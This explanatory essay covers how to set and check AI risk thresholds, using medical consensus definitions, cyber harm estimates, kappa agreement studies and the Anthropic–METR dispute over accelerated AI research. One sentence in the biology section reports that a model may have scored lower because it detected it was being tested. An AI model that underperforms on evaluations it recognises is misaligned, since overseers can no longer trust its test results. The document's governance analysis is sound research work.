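Rheumatoid arthritis gradually destroys the joints, and early treatment can prevent much of the damage. The criteria in use since 1987 mainly recognised patients with established disease. Aletaha, Neogi and colleagues (2010), in *2010 rheumatoid arthritis classification criteria*, describe how American and European specialists designed a replacement:

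1. They analysed 3,115 patients with early arthritis to see which signs best predicted that a doctor would start methotrexate, a standard drug for the disease, within a year.
2. A panel of 24 rheumatologists discussed real cases and used software that asked them to make trade-offs between signs. Their choices gave each sign a weight, and the weights added up to a score from 0 to 100.
3. The panel looked at 50 cases ranked by score and marked where "probable" arthritis became "definite". The marks ranged from 60.0 to 70.3, with an average of 65.7.
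4. The researchers applied the score to three groups of patients. Its ability to separate those who received the drug from those who did not levelled off at 66 or 67 in each group.

They found that both methods gave a cutoff of about 66, but chose 60 to miss fewer patients. They then simplified the scale, so the cutoff became 6 points out of 10. A patient with four inflamed small joints (3 points), a weakly positive antibody test (2) and symptoms for at least six weeks (1) just qualifies.

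The agreement between the experts and the data is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods relied on doctors' opinions of who was at risk. The data recorded which patients doctors had chosen to treat, not whose joints later deteriorated. Still, Aletaha and colleagues published each step, so readers can see that the final line is about six points more cautious than the panel's average.

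A panel of AI experts that rated written test results could likewise mark where "probably dangerous" becomes "dangerous", then lower the line by a stated amount. The panel would not need outcome data, but it would learn only where experts believe the danger lies.

### Adding up expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to link the line directly to harm. They divide the danger into pathways, which are different ways to carry out an attack, and estimate the harm from each:

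expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate the harm that AI adds in a year by adding up the harm from the pathways with AI and subtracting the total without it. The table shows three of their ten cyber pathways for a model that is as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and that anyone could use through the company's servers.

| Pathway | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI |
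|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million attempts × 10% × $10,000 = $80 billion | 16 million more × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion |
| Fraudulent business emails | 2 million × 17% × $250,000 = $85 billion | 300,000 more × 20% × $250,000 = $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | 50,000 × 50% × $4 million = $100 billion | 5,000 more × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion |
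| All ten pathways | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of these inputs are their assumptions. The $500 billion comes from a separate study of global cybercrime, whose 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose values for the ten pathways that would add up to that total. The 60 percent success rate for ransomware comes from Mythos Preview, which took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers say nobody should use the figures to decide on a release without independent validation.

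The total depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of a ransomware-style attack, they got an overall chance of 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the success rate on the test network. Using that figure for the two pathways that rely on the network result would lower the total to about $52 billion.

Other choices make the total too low. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the additional attacks, as if existing criminals gained nothing from AI. If all phishing attempts succeeded 12 percent of the time, AI would add $35.2 billion through phishing alone, not $19.2 billion. The calculation also leaves out the help AI gives defenders, which would lower the total. But even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from the less skilled attackers, about $18 billion would remain.

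Anterola and colleagues judge whether a release is acceptable by comparing the added harm with $1 billion, the property damage figure in California's SB 53. The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while their estimate of added harm is a yearly total. They then adjust for who can use the model.

| Access | Assumed exposure, compared with public access | Added harm per year |
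|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45 to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1 to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Nearly 0% | Under $0.01 billion |

The estimated harm from public access exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest figure for global cybercrime. Limiting access to vetted customers keeps the harm below that amount, but only because of the assumed exposure, which runs from 0.1 percent for low-skilled criminals to 9 percent for state hackers. Nobody has measured those percentages. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and a company that chose its own exposure figures could make almost any release look acceptable. The more useful result for an auditor is that vetting and other safeguards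 would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the harm under $1 billion.

More fundamentally, this calculation gives little reason to set the capability threshold at the first complete takeover of the network. Even if the model never took over the network, the estimated added harm would be $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference figure, because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common crime. Either companies should have restricted much weaker models, or the assumed increases in common crime are too large for those models.

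### A floor at the first success

Anterola and colleagues do draw the line there, but they say the choice does not depend on the dollar figures. They propose a minimum standard that every company would share and could make stricter. The lowest cyber level applies if a model completes all 32 steps of the test network at least once with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. No model had done so before 2026. Anterola and colleagues argue that a line between never and sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a line at, say, a 5 percent success rate.

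One proposed rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run isn't enough to cross the line. But under the proposal's statistical method, one success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25 percent, and a single success is always enough, however many attempts are made. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing the line in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty.

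The jump from zero also hides steadier progress in the average number of steps completed, which rose from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to 16 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 22 for Mythos Preview in April. As with blood glucose, the apparent jump may partly depend on what the researchers count. It also depends on the token budget, because models do better with more tokens and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million.

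Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had passed this minimum level by April, so it can't distinguish between today's most capable models. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding and exploiting real software flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems without human help, but give no cut-offs for them.

For automated AI research, they look for a line that the wording of all three major companies' thresholds could already accommodate. They settle on progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. This produces as much extra progress as Anthropic's doubling would in a year:

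- five times the trend for three months: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months of progress
- twice the trend for a year: (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of progress

The two rules can still lead to different conclusions. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Anterola and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times its earlier trend. That pace would be more than a doubling if it lasted a year, but it is well below the shared floor. A line that every company can accept will usually be close to the least demanding one.

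### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to set even a provisional cut-off. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no useful figures for any of these and can't check their estimates against actual outcomes.

The available tests don't supply the missing evidence. Most cover the early stages of an attack, where the main obstacle is a lack of information, and few cover the later, more physical stages. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set its warning level at 2, but the trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so nobody can say whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is below that level.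 The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, possibly because it detected that it was being tested.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a floor would require but do not set one. Experts would estimate, as a range, how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, and thousands of computer simulations would combine the ranges. The floor would apply if the overall chance of success rose by more than a set ratio, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the results. With a ratio of 2, a company would act if there were at least a 10 percent probability that the model more than doubled an attacker's chance of success. Under the cost rule, this treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, a weighting that a panel should choose deliberately.

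Some people would count help from AI only at the hardest stages, because they think help with planning changes little while the physical work remains difficult. This is only partly right. When success requires every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling the chance at any stage doubles the total. Help with planning makes little difference only when planning is already almost certain to succeed.

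### Bayesian networks

The expected-harm calculation treats the pathways as separate, but a password stolen through phishing can also be used to start a ransomware attack. A Bayesian network can represent such connections as a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. When evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others.

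*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes this method and illustrates it with phishing. The relevant factors include how realistic a model's messages are, how well it tailors them to the victim, how much of the attack it automates, and how good the defences are. Real incidents can also serve as evidence. In 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month.

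To see how a network could work with the cost rule, suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10 percent chance that a model can carry out a dangerous attack. Suppose also that they have a test that 80 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones would pass.

| Result | Calculation | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) | 64% |
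| Fails | (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) | 2.3% |
| Fails two independent tests | (0.10 × 0.20²) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20² + 0.90 × 0.95²) | 0.5% |

If the line is at 1 percent, the model must fail two tests to be cleared. That assumes the tests are independent, and they often won't be. If the evaluators gave the model poor tools, it may have failed both tests for the same reason. A network can include the quality of the tools as a variable that affects both results, so that the second failure counts for less.

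The method still needs starting probabilities. If one expert thinks the initial chance is 10 percent and another thinks it is 1 percent, only the first will want further tests after one failure. A network lets them find the source of their disagreement, but may not resolve it where there are few incidents to learn from, as in biology.

### Lines that give early warning

A company also needs time to respond. If it starts work on safeguards only when a model reaches the dangerous level, it may have to delay the model for months or release it without them. It can avoid this by setting a lower warning line. How much lower depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build.

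For example, on the test network, the average for Anthropic's best model rose from 16 steps with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 22 with Mythos Preview in April, or about three steps a month. If 22 steps were the dangerous level and safeguards took three months to prepare, the warning line would need to be nine steps lower, at 13. But Opus 4.5 had completed only 11, so Opus 4.6 would have been the first model to cross the warning line, two months before Mythos Preview reached the dangerous level. Because models improve in jumps, the margin has to allow for a large one. The calculation is also crude because some steps are much harder than others.

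The margin must be wider if the tests underestimate what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent on the test network when models received 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. If that gain applied to the number of steps, a model that completed 14 steps with 10 million tokens could complete 22 with 100 million. A company that tested with only 10 million would have to lower its warning line from 13 steps to about 8.

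A low warning line will produce many false alarms, but they can do little harm if they only lead to more testing. Suppose that missing a danger is 99 times as bad as needlessly restricting a model, and that another round of testing is a tenth as bad as the restriction. The cost rule then sets the line for restrictions at a 1 percent chance of danger and the line for more testing at about 0.1 percent, provided the tests would reliably find the danger. In practice, the warning line can't be lowered indefinitely. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms from patient monitors respond more slowly, and evaluators who investigate one harmless model after another may become less careful.

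## Testing whether independent evaluators reach the same verdict

A panel can vote unanimously for a definition that its users then interpret differently. To check for this, researchers have several people judge the same cases independently and count how often their verdicts match. Medical researchers have tested many consensus definitions this way, often years after hospitals adopted them, and agreement has frequently been poor.

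### Measuring agreement

Researchers calculate kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators each read files on 40 AI models. They agree that 30 models have not crossed a threshold and that 4 have. They disagree on the other 6, with each evaluator flagging 3 that the other cleared. They agree on 34 of the 40 models, or 85 percent.

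Each evaluator called 7 models "crossed" and 33 "not crossed". If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 71 percent of the files:

(33 ÷ 40)² + (7 ÷ 40)² ≈ 0.71

kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

The evaluators achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. This result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. In every case in the table, the evaluators split evenly on 6 of the 40 files.

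| Both say "not crossed" | Both say "crossed" | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 30 | 4 | 85% | 71% | 0.48 |
| 33 | 1 | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |

When positives are rare, two evaluators can agree on most files by almost always saying "not crossed", so the same 85 percent agreement is less impressive and kappa is lower. Some statisticians regard this drop as a defect and prefer an adjusted kappa that assumes both verdicts are equally common, which gives 0.70 in all three rows. But a regulator would want to know that in the last row, the evaluators flagged 7 models between them and agreed on only one. Publishing the full counts beside the kappa is safest.

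Many researchers describe their results with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that these divisions were arbitrary.

### Reading chest X-rays

In acute lung injury and its severe form, acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflammation makes the lungs fill with fluid. A 1994 consensus definition required low blood oxygen and cloudy patches in both lungs on a chest X-ray, without signs that heart failure was the cause. A machine measures the oxygen level, but someone has to judge whether the X-ray meets the definition.

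In *Interobserver Variability in Applying a Radiographic Definition for ARDS* (1999), Rubenfeld, Caldwell and colleagues showed 28 X-rays of critically ill patients to 21 experts on acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.55. The strictest reader thought 36 percent of the X-rays met the definition, and the most liberal thought 71 percent did. A drug trial that relied on the most liberal reader would have found about twice as many eligible patients from the same X-rays as one that relied on the strictest.

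A new panel revised the definition in 2012 and clarified the wording on X-rays. In *Interobserver Reliability of the Berlin ARDS Definition*, Sjoding, Hofer and colleagues (2018) had clinicians independently review the records of 205 patients with failing lungs. Kappa for the whole diagnosis was 0.50. The two studies addressed different questions, so they can't show whether the revision made agreement worse, but it clearly hadn't solved the problem. Differences in how clinicians read the images accounted for 67 percent of the disagreements.

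This breakdown is probably the most useful part of the study for anyone writing a threshold, because it shows that one criterion caused most of the disagreement. A panel that knew only the overall kappa might have rewritten every criterion.

Sjoding and colleagues also estimated what would happen if hospitals averaged several opinions. With three independent reviewers, reliability rose from 0.50 to 0.75, which is what a standard formula for averaging predicts:

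(3 × 0.50) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75

This remedy is cheap and needs no change to the definition. It works when reviewers make independent, random errors. But if half the reviewers understand a word one way and half another, a panel of three will adopt whichever reading happens to get two votes.

Training has a mixed record of improving agreement. Meade, Cook and colleagues (2000) had intensive care doctors and a radiologist read 778 X-rays from 99 patients. Two readers who had practised together and settled their differences beforehand reached kappas of 0.72 to 0.88, while pairs that included someone without this practice reached only 0.38 to 0.55. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2017) trained intensive care doctors in China with sample X-rays that a European medical society had published to explain the 2012 definition. Agreement was poor before the training and did not improve significantly.

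People may learn more from discussing disagreements face to face than from studying examples. But the first result comes from a single pair, and two people who practise together can also develop habits that nobody else has. If an AI company trained its evaluators this way, they might agree closely with one another but still differ from a regulator's staff.

### Judging sepsis from written cases

The closest model for testing an AI threshold is a vignette study, in which everyone judges the same written cases. In *Diagnosing Sepsis Is Subjective and Highly Variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent five vignettes to 94 physicians, most of them intensive care specialists. Each vignette described a patient with a suspected or confirmed infection and failing organs. The physicians had to choose among sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock, a milder inflammatory state and none of these.

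Most of the doctors (83 percent) were confident that they could apply the consensus definitions of the time, but the kappa for their agreement was only 0.29. It was even lower, 0.23, on the simpler question of whether a patient had at least severe sepsis. Kappa would have been higher if the vignettes had included some obviously healthy people, but all five described borderline patients, the kind for whom doctors need a definition.

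*Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) compared three senior physicians in one intensive care unit at a German hospital, who rated 126 patients in pairs. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a patient had sepsis but only slightly on whether the patient had a suspected infection, although infection is part of the definition of sepsis.

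The physicians had no written instructions, so they may have recognised sepsis from the overall picture without settling what "suspected" meant. They also worked in the same unit and presumably shared its habits, while the 94 physicians mostly did not know one another. AI evaluators can likewise reach the same verdict for different reasons, which may lead to different verdicts on the next model. A test within one company is also likely to show more agreement than a test across several.

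### How much agreement is enough

The American Psychiatric Association tested draft definitions for DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, at 11 medical centres in the United States and Canada before publishing the manual in 2013. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, and neither knew the other's diagnosis. They conducted ordinary clinical interviews without a fixed script.

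Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) had enough patients to report on 23 diagnoses. Some of the results for adults were:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety and depression | about 0 |

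Researchers already disagreed about whether results like these were acceptable. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues, who were involved in the trials, had argued in 2012 that a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Robert Spitzer, who led the manual's third edition, and two colleagues objected that this was far too lenient. In 1980, that edition had described a kappa of 0.7 or above as good agreement.

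Kraemer and colleagues had a reasonable case. Many earlier studies used specially trained interviewers and carefully selected patients, so their figures were higher than ordinary clinics could achieve. Diagnoses elsewhere in medicine are also often no more reliable than those in psychiatry. Spitzer's side could reply that a lower standard isn't good enough for patients just because a higher one is hard to reach. A kappa of 0.28 means that whether a person is diagnosed with depression depends a good deal on which clinician they see.

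Regier and colleagues labelled the range from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" when they published the results. The association dropped mixed anxiety and depression but kept the definition of major depression, which would have been hard to withdraw whatever the trials had shown, because doctors and researchers had relied on it for decades. AI thresholds are new enough that a panel could still discard one that failed such a trial.

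*Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of getting a second opinion on psychiatric patients. When the second clinician listened to a recording of the first interview, the average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.80. When the second clinician conducted a new interview, it was 0.47. Patients describe themselves differently on different days, and clinicians ask different questions. A recording removes both sources of disagreement, so the higher figure measures only how consistently clinicians interpret the same answers.

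AI evaluators can all read the same file of test results, or each team can run its own tests on the model, with its own tools and number of attempts. Agreement will almost certainly be higher when they all read the same file.

### A definition that triggers a legal duty

A doctor can change a diagnosis the next morning. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, a government that decides an outbreak meets the definition must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Some diseases, such as smallpox, always count. For most other events, officials answer four questions and must notify if at least two answers are yes:

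- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

In 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited the responsible offices in 193 countries to apply these questions to ten invented events. About three-quarters responded. A separate expert panel judged the same events. The researchers published the results in 2011 as *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?*

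The typical majority was 80 percent for the six events that most offices would have reported, but only 55 percent for the other four. With a 55–45 split, two offices chosen at random would agree about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5), which is no better than chance.

The offices erred mainly toward over-reporting. Typically, 82 percent agreed with the expert panel when it thought an event required notification, but only 51 percent agreed when it thought an event did not, so nearly half would have reported it anyway. Over-reporting is sensible when a missed epidemic does far more harm than a needless notification, but AI companies may lean the other way because they bear the losses from false alarms themselves.

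Haustein and colleagues recommended clearer definitions and more specific criteria. Even officials whose job was to apply the terms "serious", "unusual" and "significant" could not do so consistently, and AI companies' thresholds use similar words. The study was also fairly simple to run. The researchers invented the events, so no country had to disclose a real outbreak, and everyone judged identical facts.

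### Anthropic, METR and the doubling of progress

No comparable test of an AI capability threshold seems to exist. In the closest case, Anthropic and the evaluator METR tried to decide whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic and METR first disagreed about a staff survey. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

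The small sample alone is a serious problem. If one in ten of a company's researchers believed that a model had crossed a threshold, a random sample of 16 would have a 19 percent chance of including none of them (0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.19). METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own evaluations and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

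By August the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, so it had not met the threshold. It also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

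METR read the private version and published a review on November 5. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. It calculated that figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The two organisations agreed more than these statements suggest. They had similar evidence, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both leaned towards the view that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported this likelier answer, while METR emphasised that the models could still have crossed the threshold. If the organisations had used a graded scale that included "cannot be excluded", they might well have chosen the same grade.

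METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks on it, with access to internal data and interviews with Anthropic's researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

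Others soon reached their own verdicts. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's conclusion about its newest model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and called such assessments "a function of vibes".

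| Date in November | Who | What they judged | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | METR | The models of July 15 | Plausible |
| 6 | Cotra | Anthropic's recent pace of progress | Yes |
| 9 | Anthropic, in a system card | Claude Mythos 5.2 | No, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 | Anthropic, in a securities filing | Its overall pace and its expectations of future models | Yes |
| 11 | Mowshowitz | The system card's verdict on Mythos 5.2 | Disagreed with the "no" |

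Kappa can't measure this disagreement, because these people weren't judging the same case. METR had also read Anthropic's conclusion before forming its own. But the episode still shows where verdicts on a threshold can differ.

#### Disagreement about the data

The main measurement was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice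 as Fast* (2026).

Rewording the threshold would not narrow that range. The best estimate is so close to the cut-off that two careful teams could easily reach opposite verdicts. If each team's estimate were equally likely to fall above or below two, and their errors were independent, the teams would disagree half the time.

In informal polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains why this might be compatible with only a doubling of the rate of progress. Progress comes partly from computing power and partly from better algorithms, and in Anthropic's example each contributes a factor of 3 to the normal ninefold yearly gain. Doubling the rate would make the yearly gain 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 27, or 3<sup>3</sup>, which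 is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in Cotra's simple model their working speed has to increase by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which here would be nine times. An evaluator who mistook the staff's figure of 12 for the quantity in the threshold would think that Anthropic had passed the threshold long ago.

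#### Disagreement about the wording

Evaluators could also disagree even if they all accepted the same figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts a doubling in the rate of progress that the company can "observe or expect", but gives no date by which an expected doubling must occur. Suppose progress is now 1.8 times the old rate and everyone forecasts 2.2 times by next summer. One evaluator could conclude that the company has already met the threshold, and another that it won't meet it until next summer.

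Anthropic had good reason to include expectations. On November 2 it added to its securities filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

The policy's two baselines, the fastest pace before AI helped much and the pace expected now without that help, can also give different answers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, the calculation is:

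- current rate, with the old rate as 1: 1.9
- extra progress: 1.9 − 1 = 0.9
- part of the extra progress not due to AI: 0.9 × 20% = 0.18
- expected rate without AI: 1 + 0.18 = 1.18
- current rate compared with that: 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

An evaluator who compares today's pace with the past gets a ratio of 1.9 and may round it to two, while one who compares it with what the pace would be today without AI gets 1.6. Cotra's summary of the rule uses the first comparison, but the policy requires the pace to double by both measures.

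The word "attributable" is less of a problem than it could be, because METR's 80 percent would satisfy almost any reading of "substantially attributable". But METR thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, so an evaluator's answer may depend on which months they examine. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

The threshold also concerns "aggregate capabilities", while METR's conclusion covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. AP (2026) reported, without that qualification, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. If AI has sped up progress less on open-ended work, whether the pace of aggregate progress has doubled depends on how much weight that work gets, which the policy doesn't specify.

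A model could also meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers, but much less of the argument was about this route. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic reached a similar view.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement about the data because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

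A second opinion isn't always compulsory either. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers models that the company believes have crossed this threshold. If the company wrongly decides that the models haven't crossed it, the requirement doesn't apply, even though a second opinion would be most valuable then. Anthropic gave METR access anyway, and its oversight trust can also request a review. But it would be safer to require a review whenever the company's estimate is close to the threshold.

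### A reliability study for AI thresholds

A vignette study could show how much disagreement comes from the wording, because every evaluator would have the same data. One manageable design would be:

1. The organisers write 60 evidence files, each with the test results, number of attempts, tools and expert comments for one model. Some models are real and others invented. About a third are clearly below the threshold, a third clearly above it and a third close to it.
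2. They remove the names of the model and company, and any sign of whether the company released the model. They alter results that evaluators might recognise.
3. They recruit 12 evaluators from AI companies, government institutes, auditing firms and universities.
4. Each evaluator judges 20 files alone and records a verdict, a level of confidence and the criterion that decided it. Every file gets four independent verdicts.
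5. Before anyone opens a file, the organisers publish the minimum kappa and what will happen if the threshold falls short.

If a file took two hours to read, the work would take each evaluator one working week. A smaller study could easily mislead. In the earlier example of two evaluators and 40 files, the 95 percent confidence interval around the kappa of 0.48 runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.86, so the threshold could be nearly useless or excellent.

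The mix of files matters as much as the minimum. An organiser who wanted a good result could fill the study with obvious cases, so the mix has to be public beforehand too. The organiser should report agreement on the borderline files separately, since these resemble the models that companies and regulators will argue about.

A minimum of 0.6 would be a reasonable start. The chest X-ray criterion would have narrowly failed and the sepsis definitions would have failed badly, but the DSM-5 trials show that clinicians can exceed 0.6 for some conditions even when they interview patients separately. Evaluators who share a file have an easier task than those clinicians, which supports a higher minimum, perhaps 0.7. A threshold that triggers a legal duty might need an even higher one.

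Organisers could also test two wordings at once. For the research threshold, half the evaluators might decide whether the company can "observe or expect" a doubling, and the other half whether progress over the past 12 months was at least twice the average of the previous 24. If evaluators in the second group agreed with each other much more often on the same files, the first wording would be the source of the disagreement. The organisers would then have to decide whether to drop "expect" and lose the early warning it provides, or keep it and specify a date and a minimum probability.

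The evaluators' recorded reasons would help the panel revise the definition. If evaluators disagreed mainly over who counts as a novice, the panel could rewrite that phrase and keep the rest. Sjoding and colleagues' breakdown would have allowed a similarly narrow revision of the X-ray criterion. The organisers would need new files for the next test, because evaluators who had discussed the old ones would remember the answers.

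A threshold that passed would need a harder test, in which separate teams examine the same model from scratch. Each team would get the same access and budget and would not see the others' results until all had submitted a verdict. This would cost far more, so organisers could probably afford to test only a handful of models, too few for a meaningful kappa. They could still compare how many attempts each team allowed the model, what tools each team built and where their results differed. Companies could supply older models, which would reveal fewer commercial secrets than the unreleased ones METR studied.

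## Checking medical definitions against what happened to patients

Evaluators can agree on every verdict and still be wrong. Sepsis and the lung condition ARDS have no reference standard, so researchers test a definition's predictive validity, which is how well it separates patients who later have a bad outcome from those who don't. The outcome is usually death in hospital, because hospitals routinely record it and it is hard to dispute.

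### Measuring a prediction

A lower cut-off on a score such as SOFA, which adds up points for failing organs, catches more of the patients who will die but also flags more who will survive. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of deaths caught against the share of survivors wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off.

The area under the curve sums up the graph in one number. Suppose a researcher picks one patient who died and one who survived, both at random. The area is the chance that the patient who died had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an area of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly. In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) call 0.6 to 0.7 poor, 0.7 to 0.8 adequate, 0.8 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent.

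### Berlin: four criteria that added nothing

By 2011, doctors had several complaints about the 1994 definition of ARDS. It did not specify how sudden an "acute" onset had to be, ventilator settings could change the oxygen reading, and doctors disagreed about how to read the X-rays. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine appointed three chairs, who picked a panel from Europe and North America. After two days of discussion in Berlin, the panel had a draft definition. *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (ARDS Definition Task Force, 2012) describes the draft and the tests that followed.

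The draft had three grades of severity, based on the pressure of oxygen in the patient's blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe. A low ratio means that the lungs are passing on little of the oxygen they receive. The condition was mild at 200 to 300, moderate at 100 to 200 and severe at 100 or below. For the severe grade, the panel also wanted to use four other variables:

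- cloudy patches in at least three quarters of the chest X-ray
- a high ventilator pressure at the end of each breath
- stiff lungs
- a large volume of air breathed out per minute, adjusted for carbon dioxide

A patient had to meet the X-ray and pressure requirements and at least one of the other two. The panel had reasons for each choice; stiffness, for example, largely reflects how much of the lung has stopped working. The panel then tested the draft on pooled records of 4,188 patients from four datasets, each collected at several hospitals, and on 269 patients with more detailed measurements.

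| Rule for severe ARDS | Patients who met it | Share of all patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen ratio and the extra requirements | 507 | 14% | 45% |
| Low oxygen ratio alone | 1,031 | 28% | 45% |

The task force dropped the extra requirements because they halved the severe group without identifying patients at higher risk. It acknowledged that without this test it would have proposed a needlessly complex definition.

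Part of the problem may have been the panel's cut-offs rather than the measures it chose. When the researchers searched for better cut-offs, much stiffer lungs or a still larger volume of air did identify a riskier group, in which 52 percent of patients died, compared with 37 percent of the other severe cases. The panel reported these stricter cut-offs but left them out of the definition. That was prudent, because cut-offs found this way may not hold for new patients.

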